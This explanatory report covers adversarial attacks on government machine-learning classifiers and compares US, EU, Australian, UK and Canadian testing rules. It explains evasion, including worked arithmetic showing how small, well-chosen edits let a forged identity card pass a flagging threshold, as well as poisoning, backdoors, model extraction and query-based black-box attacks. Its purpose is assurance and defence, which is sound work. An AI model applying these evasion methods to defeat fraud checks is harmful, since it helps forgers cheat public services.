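# Adversarial robustness in the assurance of government AI

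## What adversarial robustness is and where it fits in trustworthy AI

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. It matters to governments because public agencies use such models to check identities, screen claims and applications, and match faces. Some people gain when those checks go wrong. A fraudster wants a forged passport to pass, while a saboteur might want the system to flag so many honest applicants that staff stop trusting it.

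Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies these attacks, is older than the current wave of AI. In 2004 researchers demonstrated attacks on the simple classifiers then used as spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to attack neural networks. This history comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

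A public agency's practical task is assurance, which means producing and reviewing evidence that a system meets stated requirements. The agency must keep the system secure, treat people fairly and explain its decisions, and these requirements can conflict when they apply to the same model. For example, a stricter check catches more forgeries but may also stop more honest people, and an explanation detailed enough to help a claimant appeal may also help a forger.

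### Scores, thresholds and small changes

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a benefits agency that accepts claims online might use one to flag forged identity documents. The developer trains the classifier on images that people have labelled genuine or forged, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as closely as it can. The model then gives each new document a score, which rises with the signs of forgery. The system flags any document that scores at or above a threshold the agency chooses.

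A working system would take in thousands of pixel values. A toy version with two measurements is enough to show the arithmetic. Let *x*₁ be the irregularity of the lettering and *x*₂ the traces of editing around the photograph, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with

score = 0.6 × *x*₁ + 0.4 × *x*₂

and a threshold of 0.50. A forged card with *x*₁ = 0.60 and *x*₂ = 0.50 scores 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.56, so the system flags it. Now the forger tidies the lettering and softens the edge of the photograph, which lowers each measurement by 0.07. The score becomes 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 0.43 = 0.49, and the card passes. It is exactly as forged as before.

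The direction of the change matters as much as its size. If the lettering had improved by 0.07 but the edge of the photograph had got worse by 0.07, the score would have been 0.546 and the card would still have failed. Each of the two measurements can move up or down by 0.07, and only one of the four combinations gets this card through. A forger who knows the weights can work out which one. In general, if an attacker can change every measurement of a linear classifier by up to ε, the score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the weights (ignoring their signs). Here that sum is 1, so changing each measurement by more than 0.06 in the right direction is enough for the card to pass.

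That sum explains much of why image classifiers are vulnerable. Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. Changing every input by 0.001, always in the harmful direction, moves the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.001, a hundredth as much. So a classifier can correctly label a grainy photograph and still mislabel one that looks cleaner but contains smaller, deliberately chosen changes.

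An attacker who can inspect a neural network can calculate its gradient, the local slope of the score with respect to each pixel, and use it in place of the weights of a simple weighted sum. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step along the gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the permitted amount of change. Why networks are so sensitive is still debated. One explanation that Vassilev and colleagues mention is that networks rely on image features that do not match what people see.

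The permitted amount of change is part of the attack budget, which is the set of limits on what the attacker in a test may change, know or spend. The toy classifier withstands changes of 0.05 to this card but fails at 0.07, so calling it "robust" is meaningless without a stated budget.

If the agency lowered the threshold to 0.45, the classifier would catch the altered card. It would also flag a worn but genuine card with *x*₁ = 0.50 and *x*₂ = 0.40, which scores 0.46. This raises the false alarm rate, the share of genuine cases that the classifier wrongly flags, and harms people with old documents. The forger could still evade the new threshold by changing each measurement by 0.12.

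### The main families of attack

The forger's edits are an evasion attack, in which someone changes an input at the time of use so that the model misclassifies it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. It can be physical and even conspicuous. One research team printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition systems, and people have worn masks and wigs to get past the identity checks on US unemployment claims. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a targeted false negative, where something malicious passes as harmless, from a targeted false positive, where the attacker degrades the service by triggering false alarms. In a benefits system, those alarms would fall on honest claimants.

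A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the training process so that the resulting model makes errors. If the benefits agency retrained its classifier on cases that staff had closed, every forgery that staff had accepted would enter the next training set labelled "genuine", and a patient forger could exploit that. Shipp and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" attack on models that train continuously on live data, in which the attacker shifts the data so gradually that no single step raises an alert. Poisoning can make a model useless for everyone or cause errors only in a few chosen cases. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies only the samples and does not control their labels.

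A backdoor is a planted behaviour that makes a model err only when a chosen trigger appears in the input, such as a small mark in one corner of a card. The attacker usually needs to influence both the training data and the document submitted later, though Vassilev and colleagues note that control of the source code can also work, particularly when an organisation outsources training. A buyer may miss a backdoor because ordinary test documents do not carry the trigger, and the model's clean performance (its results on unmanipulated inputs) can look normal.

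Other attacks take information out of the model. Model extraction means copying a model, or learning how it works, from its answers to queries. An attacker can then test attacks on the copy, in private and for as long as it takes, before submitting anything to the benefits agency. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That could be damaging in itself for the agency, since a record in the "forged" part of the training set marks its owner as a suspected fraudster.

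### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the training data and the model's architecture. Few real forgers know this much, but testers assume they do, both to see how the system performs in the worst case and because a defence that depends on secrecy may not last. Adaptive attacks, which testers design using knowledge of the defence they are trying to defeat, fall into this category.

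A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge and uses the system through its normal interface. The difficulty of the attack depends heavily on how much that interface reveals. If it returns scores, the attacker can make small changes to an image, see how the score changes, and estimate the gradient. If it returns only the final label, the attacker can still trace where the answer changes from "flagged" to "passed", but this takes more queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques succeed with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. That figure comes from research in which the attacker can query freely, and a claims portal that takes days to reply would be much harder to attack this way.

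Gray-box attackers know more about a system than black-box attackers but less than white-box attackers. They may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model but not the training data. An agency that names the commercial product it bought gives outsiders some of this knowledge.

Keeping a model secret gives less protection than one might expect, because attacks can transfer from one model to another. An attacker can train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples on it, and submit them to the real system, sometimes without querying it first. This works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. Transfer does not always succeed, and secrecy still makes attacks harder, but an agency cannot base its case for a system's robustness on keeping the model secret.

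### The editions of NIST's taxonomy

Most of this vocabulary comes from a document that NIST keeps revising. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was the first draft. NIST replaced it with a new draft in March 2023, published the guidelines in January 2024, and released a final edition with a restructured section on generative AI in March 2025. This last edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, treats generative AI separately from predictive AI, which sorts cases or estimates quantities and includes forgery classifiers. The edition gives each attack an identifier that an assessor can cite: NISTAML.022 for evasion, NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, NISTAML.031 for model extraction and NISTAML.033 for membership inference.

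A draft of the next edition, Hamin (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, appeared on 9 November 2026 with the same title and most of the same authors. NIST is taking comments until 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) described the draft as focused on attacks on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In January, NIST had used the Federal Register (2026) to ask for information on the security of such systems.

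It is unclear whether NIST has kept the predictive part of the taxonomy. The abstract still refers to types of machine-learning method and stages of the life cycle, the keywords still include evasion, poisoning and privacy breach, and the bulletin mentions a general index of attacks alongside a new one for agents. This is consistent with keeping the predictive taxonomy but does not confirm it. For a document classifier, the March 2025 edition remains the one to cite, by date. In the newer documents, NIST writes "super intelligence" where it previously wrote "artificial intelligence", following an executive order of 29 September 2026. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

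### Accuracy, reliability and cybersecurity

Adversarial robustness is easy to confuse with properties that agencies already measure, such as accuracy. Accuracy is how close a model's outputs come to the truth, and developers usually estimate it on a sample that represents expected use. But attackers choose their inputs deliberately, and one who finds a kind of alteration that works can reuse it and sell it. A weakness that barely affects average accuracy can therefore account for most of the fraud that gets through.

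Reliability is the ability to perform as required over time and under given conditions. Those conditions can change without anyone intending harm, such as when claimants buy phones with different cameras or the licensing authority redesigns its driving licence. Testing against such changes is necessary, but as the 10,000-input example shows, it gives little information about how a system handles changes chosen to cause harm.

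Conventional cybersecurity protects the computers, accounts and networks around the model. It addresses a thief who steals an administrator's password and raises the threshold, but not a forger who uploads a doctored photograph through the public form. The forger has not broken into anything, and a firewall would not block the upload. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. NIST is addressing those attacks separately in its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems.

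In practice, each kind of attack can help the other. An intruder who copies the model's files becomes a white-box attacker, and one who reaches the training data can poison it. In 2020, Shipp and colleagues, writing for a working group of US defence and intelligence bodies, criticised most defensive research for covering only the model and not the rest of the pipeline, from data collection to deployment.

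### Robustness in NIST's list of trustworthy attributes

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI. In the relevant chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the agency lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable: it does the job intended for it, and goes on doing it
- safe: it does not put people, property or the environment in danger
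- secure and resilient: it resists attacks and recovers from unexpected events
- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for them
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what that output means
- privacy-enhanced: it helps to keep personal information from exposure
- fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisations behind it look for discrimination and work to reduce it

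NIST's list covers parts of adversarial robustness under different characteristics but does not name it separately. It places "robustness" under "valid and reliable" and, following an international standard, defines it as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances". Adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft appear under "secure and resilient". Membership inference also relates to "privacy-enhanced", where NIST warns that AI systems can allow inferences that identify individuals.

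A developer can test a document classifier on blurred and badly lit photographs and correctly report good results under "robustness", as NIST defines it, without having tried a single attack. Anyone assessing a supplier's file therefore has to look for evidence of attack testing under security as well. It may be missing from both places if the teams responsible for accuracy and security each assumed the other had it. These headings may change, since NIST is revising the framework.

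NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics, and "accountable and transparent" as related to all of them. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict. In NIST's view, analysis can reveal such a conflict but cannot settle it, because the answer depends on the values at stake in the setting. The benefits agency is therefore making a policy decision when it chooses how many honest claimants it will accept flagging to stop one more forger, and someone with the authority to make that decision should be on record as having made it.

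### Assurance and the people who take part in it

Assurance starts from a requirement precise enough for evidence to support or contradict it. For example, the requirement could be that a claimant with no inside knowledge, who edits the photograph within stated limits, gets a forged document past the classifier no more often than the agency has agreed to tolerate. "The classifier is secure" would be too vague. The evidence would include attacked performance, meaning the results on inputs manipulated within a stated attack budget. An assurance case is a structured argument that links the claim to its evidence and records the remaining doubts, such as untested attacks.

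Some doubt about an AI system's robustness will always remain. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that engineers adopt many defences because they seem to work. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. Pre-launch test results therefore need a date and a plan for renewing them.

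Several parties produce or examine the evidence, and they see different parts of the system. The developer knows the training data and the model's design, usually runs the first tests, and has an interest in the result. The agency knows what the classifier is for and how a mistake can harm a claimant. It sets the requirement and remains answerable for decisions made with a product it may not fully understand. An independent reviewer, who neither built the system nor depends on its launch, checks whether the evidence supports the claim and ideally repeats some of the attacks. An auditor typically comes later and checks whether the agency did what it committed to and whether the safeguards worked in use. NIST makes everyone involved jointly responsible for deciding whether AI is an appropriate tool for the purpose.

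The person affected by a decision has the least information about how it was made, but sometimes has the best evidence that it is wrong. A claimant whose genuine card the system has flagged knows that the card is genuine. An appeal can reveal the error, and a run of similar appeals could be the first sign of a fault or of someone deliberately causing false alarms. But a claimant who never learns that a classifier was involved has little reason to challenge its output, and NIST accordingly describes transparency as often necessary for redress.

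## What the rules require of public agencies

NIST's framework and taxonomy are voluntary, so neither obliges an agency to test a classifier against forgers. Binding duties come from other rules, which vary in force. The EU's AI Act is legislation. The main US federal rules are White House instructions that agencies must follow but the public cannot enforce. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom combine internal mandates with advice. All five jurisdictions broadly expect agencies to test and secure their AI, but few of the rules call for testing it with deliberate attacks.

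### When US rules treat AI as high-impact

The main US document is memorandum M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. The memo covers AI that executive agencies develop, buy or use, but not AI in national security systems. Its definition of an agency excludes state governments, so it does not bind a state office that runs unemployment claims. OMB's list of memoranda, which ran to 24 June 2026, still included M-25-21 and showed no successor. The September 2026 order on "super intelligence" did not change the memo's wording because, as Dickey notes, agencies need not rewrite existing documents.

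The strictest duties apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Vought lists 15 categories of use that he presumes to be high-impact. One covers deciding requests for critical federal benefits, controlling access to the IT systems people use to claim them, and the "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services". If the benefits agency is federal, its forgery classifier falls in that category.

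The agency can rebut the presumption. An official who concludes that a particular use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, a post every agency must fill. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the conclusion at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of it. Disagreements are usually about the words "principal basis". A use may still meet the definition when a caseworker stands between the classifier and the decision, because Vought states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

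In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, interpreted those words to mean that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and evaluates the logic before adopting the AI's work has supplied a separate justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool can then heavily influence the outcome through its recommendation and still not be subject to the safeguards. He added that other agencies had used similar logic in their latest AI inventories.

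OPM's memo concerns hiring, and if applied to the benefits agency, its reasoning would hold for only one of the classifier's two outputs. A caseworker may well examine each flagged document and reach an independent view. But probably nobody looks as closely at the documents that pass, since the classifier is there to spare staff that work. For those documents, the classifier's output may be the only basis for accepting the card, and a successful evasion attack puts a document in this group. Vought's account of AI risk expressly includes cases where a system "silently declines to take an action". An agency that cites human review to argue that its system is not high-impact therefore needs to show who reviews the documents that pass.

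### The seven minimum practices

For high-impact AI, agencies must do seven things:

1. test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the outcomes they expect in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks
2. complete an impact assessment before deployment and update it periodically
3. monitor the system in use for damage to its performance and security, and for breaches of privacy and civil rights law
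4. train the people who operate it
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
7. give users and the public a way to comment, and use what they learn

Most of the required documentation goes in the impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, its data, its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs and the schedule for reassessing it. Where relevant, the agency must describe what the data contain about groups that discrimination law protects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk sees the reviewer's comments and signs. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. They must safely stop using any high-impact AI that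 does not comply.

None of the seven practices mentions adversarial testing, and the phrase does not appear elsewhere in the memo. Vought comes closest in the last entry of a list of factors that can create or worsen risk, "the adversarial evasion or manipulation of AI". His example, someone deliberately inducing AI to misclassify an input, describes the forger's edits well. But the list does not prescribe a test for any of the risks.

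An assessor could still argue that the memo implies a duty to test for evasion. Pre-deployment tests must reflect real outcomes, a fraud detector will face fraudsters, and the memo recognises evasion as a source of risk. A test plan for such a system that included no manipulated documents would be hard to defend. An agency could reply that it had tested the classifier on thousands of real past claims, but the known forgeries in those claims are only the ones somebody caught. Successful forgeries are left out of the sample or, worse, counted as genuine.

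It is harder to tell which rules cover poisoning. Vought excludes risks to the security of training data from his definition of risks from the use of AI, which leaves them to general security policy. But a poisoned training set changes the decisions the model later makes, and the definition does cover risks to the outcomes of decisions. An agency's AI and security teams could easily each leave poisoning to the other.

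### Testing without the model, pilots and waivers

Agencies often buy a classifier without access to its internals, but Vought still requires them to test it. An agency that cannot see the code, the model or the data must use another method, such as querying the service and observing its outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results.

Querying lets the agency test the model as a black-box attacker would. Its testers can alter a forged card, see whether it passes, and try again. Sending the vendor a fixed set of documents, even one that includes forgeries, is a weaker test because the testers cannot adjust each forgery in response to the last result and the vendor sees the test. Neither method directly gives the testers the model's gradient, and neither is likely to find a backdoor whose trigger they do not know. So an agency can comply fully with the rule on restricted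 access and still know little about how its classifier would perform against an attacker with inside knowledge.

Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. Agencies should let people opt in and out "when possible" and should still apply the practices where practicable. Opting out makes little sense for a fraud check, since forgers would opt out. A pilot on live claims exposes the classifier to real attackers, and lets them practise, before the agency is required to complete its tests.

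The Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice for a specific application. The officer must first find, in a written risk assessment, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify it every year. The agency publishes a summary. These conditions are fairly strict, but no practice requires attack tests by name. An agency that has run none may therefore see no need for a waiver, and the public record would then not show that the tests are missing.

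### Authorization to operate and NIST's planned overlay

A federal agency also needs an authorization to operate, whether or not the AI is high-impact. Under Circular A-130, OMB's general policy on managing information, a senior official examines the security of an information system and formally accepts the remaining risk before the system goes live. M-25-21 leaves this process in place and keeps it separate from the acceptance of AI risk. The authorization covers the whole system, including its servers, accounts and network connections, while M-25-21 covers only the functions that rely on AI. Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) makes the agency head ultimately responsible for assuring the security of software on the agency's network.

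Officials base the authorization largely on controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy safeguards. NIST groups these controls into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact. "Impact" here means the harm a security failure would cause and is unrelated to OMB's "high-impact AI". An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system. In January 2026 NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which links attacks in NIST's taxonomy to controls in the catalogue.

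The outline gives two example uses. In one, a model predicts when equipment will need maintenance. In the other, a model automates the first screening of résumés by predicting which candidates will succeed, and the organisation updates the model after interviews and hires. The résumé screener resembles the benefits agency's classifier because people outside the organisation supply the inputs and have reason to shape them, and the results of past cases are used to retrain the model. An attacker can therefore target the model both during use and through its retraining data.

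NIST worked out 11 controls as samples and listed nearly 50 more as candidates. The samples show how much an ordinary authorization may leave out. NIST links four of them to evasion:

| Control | What the outline asks for | Already in the moderate baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact analyses (CM-04) | Check how changes to the model, software or data affect security, privacy and the model's behaviour, since small changes can introduce bias or reduce accuracy | Yes |
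| Threat modelling and vulnerability analyses (SA-11(02)) | Developers keep track of threats to the deployment and weaknesses in the model, data and tools | No |
| Quality metrics (SA-15(01)) | Set benchmarks for resilience against known attacks, and expect no deployment until the model meets the organisation's metrics | No |
| Reuse of threat and vulnerability information (SA-15(08)) | Apply lessons from existing predictive AI to new systems | No |

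An agency could implement the whole moderate baseline and obtain its authorization without having a threat model or resilience benchmark for the classifier. The quality-metrics control comes closest to requiring that a model withstand attack before it goes live, but the agency chooses the metrics.

The samples cover other attacks unevenly. Model extraction and membership inference both appear under a control against the removal of information, which suggests testing for such leaks as often as the data's sensitivity warrants. The entry on real-time monitoring describes automated detection of poisoning and evasion but lists only the identifier for model extraction. The 11 samples omit backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), and penetration testing appears only on the list of candidates. NIST called that list incomplete and asked for comments on gaps.

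NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview (NISTIR 8605) and the predictive overlay (NISTIR 8605A) by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 June. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed neither draft when NIST last updated it on 20 October, and the January outline was still the latest version. NIST aimed to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The overlay will be guidance, and NIST has said organisations may adapt it and use as many or as few of its suggestions as apply to them. An authorizing official could ask for these controls today, but only on their own judgement.

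### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU is the only one of the five whose legislation requires protection against named attacks on AI. The requirement is in Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems that pose a significant risk in areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The list includes AI that assesses whether people qualify for public benefits. A tool that only checks whether a document is genuine may or may not count as part of that assessment, so an agency should record how it classified the tool and why.

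*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses the five paragraphs of Article 15 and the doubts they raise. The first paragraph requires systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. The second requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The third requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

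The fourth paragraph covers robustness, which in the Act means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise without hostile intent. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to these, for example through backup plans. The paragraph also requires developers to address feedback loops in systems that keep learning after deployment, whose biased outputs can become training data. The benefits agency would create such a loop if it retrained its classifier on its own closed cases. The paragraph does not mention systems that learn from a fixed dataset, but Nolte and colleagues argue that these may still need protection from feedback loops because the first paragraph requires consistent accuracy.

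The fifth paragraph covers attacks, under the name of cybersecurity. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning
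- model poisoning, which manipulates components that somebody else has already trained
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, such as model extraction and membership inference
- model flaws

As with NIST's definition, a system can get good results for "robustness" under the fourth paragraph without being tested against any attack. One of the recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the Act, adds to the confusion by putting resistance to attack under "technical robustness". Nolte and colleagues trace this to the ethics guidelines from which the Act grew.

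#### What the wording leaves open

"Model flaws" has no settled meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues would read it as any flaw that lets someone exploit a weakness specific to AI. To identify such weaknesses, they propose imagining the model replaced with rules written by people and checking whether the weakness disappears. For example, a forger might get past a model by changing pixels in a way that lowers the model's score. A rule that checks the document number against a register would not have that weakness, so the weakness is specific to AI. A stolen administrator's password would work against either system, so that weakness is not specific to AI.

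The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also awkward when applied to the benefits case. Anyone may use the public claims form, so the forger has permission to upload a document, though not a false one. A staff member who deliberately closes forged claims as genuine is hardly a third party. The list of attacks covers both methods, and a court would probably interpret the phrase in light of that list, but an agency should still include both kinds of attacker in its threat model.

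The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for attacks is slightly lower, which they explain by the provider's limited control over what outsiders do. They add that no one can anticipate every attack, and that the Act allows some residual risk as long as it is tolerable given the system's purpose and the state of the art. This reading is reasonable, but it suits a forgery detector less well than most systems. A forgery detector exists to handle hostile inputs, and the level of protection considered "appropriate" for it should reflect that.

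Researchers often measure robustness as the gap between a model's accuracy on clean inputs and its accuracy on manipulated ones. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some accuracy metrics than under others. Suppose a test set holds 980 genuine documents and 20 forgeries, and manipulation gets 10 extra forgeries past the model. Overall accuracy falls by one percentage point, but the share of forgeries caught falls by 50 points, and a supplier could truthfully report either number. The Act's documentation rules also require accuracy figures for the specific groups of people the system is meant for, but Article 15 does not require information on how those groups fare when the system is under attack.

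Another difficulty is that the Act regulates systems, while most researchers test models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers should assess each component and then combine the results. For the benefits agency, that would mean testing the upload form, the image processing, the classifier and the staff checks that follow. The system might be more robust than its model if staff take a second look at high-value claims, or less robust if images are compressed poorly.

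Article 15 binds the provider, which is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An agency that builds its own classifier is a provider. An agency that buys a product is normally a deployer, and must take technical and organisational measures to use it according to the instructions. This duty partly fills a gap in the Act, which requires organisational measures against accidents but mentions only technical solutions against attacks.

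### Europe's unfinished standards and later dates

Technical standards are supposed to answer many of these questions. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains that a system built to a harmonised standard gains a legal presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. Until then, a supplier can follow a draft as good practice but gets no legal benefit from doing so.

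The most important standard here is prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems. Its scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, repeats the attacks listed in Article 15 but goes further than the article's wording on them by covering organisational as well as technical solutions. The standard is also meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a solution is adequate, which is what assessors most lack at present. The Commission first asked for the AI Act standards by April 2025, but the public enquiry on this one ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). A draft standard on AI risk management went to enquiry in the same period.

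The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have shortened their usual approval process. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive and leave any comments for the next version. This gets the standard out sooner, but the first edition may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out. A supplier that claims to comply with prEN 18282 should therefore name the edition.

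Agencies also have more time to comply than the original Act gave them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

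Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Even without such a modification, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the benefits agency's classifier is high-risk and enters service in early 2027, it could run for more than three years before Article 15 applied to it. If the same product launched in January 2028, it would have to comply from its first day.

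The exemption gives agencies an incentive not to update their classifiers. Detecting new kinds of forgery requires new training data and sometimes a new model, and a large enough change would make the legal duties apply before 2030. An agency that left an ageing classifier alone could stay exempt until then, while forgers got better at fooling the classifier.

### Australia's "must" and "should"

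The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets digital policy for the Australian government, has issued a technical standard for government AI. Statement 28 covers testing for safety, robustness and reliability, and uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

Agencies must test a system's speed and use of resources under load. They must test its safety measures by causing failures, including by giving the system "incorrect or harmful inputs". They must also test the reliability of its output with prolonged stress tests, edge cases and extreme conditions. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, follows as a recommendation (a "should"). Examples include dataset and model poisoning, backdoors, evasion, and reverse engineering of the model and its data, which together cover most of the attacks in NIST's taxonomy for predictive AI.

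An agency can meet every "must" in Statement 28 without adversarial testing. It can satisfy the requirement on harmful inputs by uploading corrupted files, blank pages and a folder of known forgeries, which shows how the system handles bad inputs somebody thought of beforehand. An adversarial tester searches for inputs nobody has yet seen, starting with a forgery the classifier catches and changing it until the classifier accepts it. An agency that ran only the first kind of test could correctly report that it had tested harmful inputs, so a reader of that report would need to ask how the testers chose them.

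### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK's most specific document on attacks is the voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover the life of a system from design to disposal, and "shall" marks a requirement for organisations that choose to follow the code. Developers and the organisations that operate AI systems shall analyse the threats to those systems, and their threat modelling should address AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference. Developers shall test systems for security before release, and operators shall test them before deployment. The code recommends using independent security testers with relevant skills.

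The detailed advice on attacks is optional, but a UK agency that ignored the code would still have legal duties. When an organisation processes personal data, data protection law requires security appropriate to the risk, including a process for regularly testing whether the safeguards work. Equality law requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Both laws apply to a forgery classifier, but they are general and were not written with evasion attacks in mind.

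Canada approaches the problem through administrative fairness. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019 and since amended, is mandatory for most federal departments. It covers technology that assists or replaces officials' judgement, so the argument that a person made the final decision would help a department less than it would help a US agency. Before launch, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties in areas such as peer review, explanation and human involvement.

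Canada's directive requires departments to test for unintended bias before launch and to monitor outcomes afterwards. It also requires security risk assessments and appropriate safeguards under the government's general security policy. A department could identify the risk of evasion through such an assessment, but only if someone thought to include it. The directive is therefore more detailed about unfair treatment than about deliberate attempts to deceive an AI system, the reverse of the UK's cyber security code.

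### The regimes compared

| Regime | Binding? | Attack testing | Fairness | Transparency | Independent review | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | Testing required; adversarial testing not named | Impact assessment covers civil rights and discrimination | Public summaries of waivers and determinations | Reviewer inside the agency, outside the development team | Required, including security |
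| US: NIST overlay outline | No; early draft | Threat modelling and resilience benchmarks; penetration testing a candidate | Bias noted when configurations change | Not its subject | Not its subject | Real-time monitoring for signs of attack |
| EU: AI Act | Yes, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest | Measures required against named attacks; test method left to standards | Accuracy documented for specific groups | Instructions for use state accuracy | Assessment before launch, which most Annex III providers carry out themselves | Consistent performance throughout the lifecycle |
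| Australia: Statement 28 | "Must" and "should" criteria | Harmful inputs "must"; adversarial testing "should" | Outside this statement | Outside this statement | Outside this statement | Outside this statement |
| UK: AI cyber security code | No; general law binds | Security testing before release and deployment | Left to equality law | Left mainly to other policy | Independent testers recommended | Included in the code |
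| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes, for most federal departments | General security risk assessment | Bias testing before launch | Notice and explanation, depending on impact level | Peer review at higher impact levels | Monitoring of outcomes |

The rules usually impose a binding duty to test or assess the system but leave attacks to guidance, a draft standard or the agency's discretion. The EU goes furthest by naming the attacks, but Article 15 sets neither an attack budget nor an acceptable failure rate. A supplier could therefore describe either 50 crude edits or a week-long adaptive attack as adversarial testing.

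The rules also address fairness and security separately. The fairness provisions cover how a system treats different groups, and the security provisions cover whether it withstands manipulation. An agency could pass both sets of checks without learning whether a defence against forgers raises the false alarm rate for people with old or foreign documents, or whether an attacker could cause false alarms for one particular group, because none of the provisions clearly requires it to find out.

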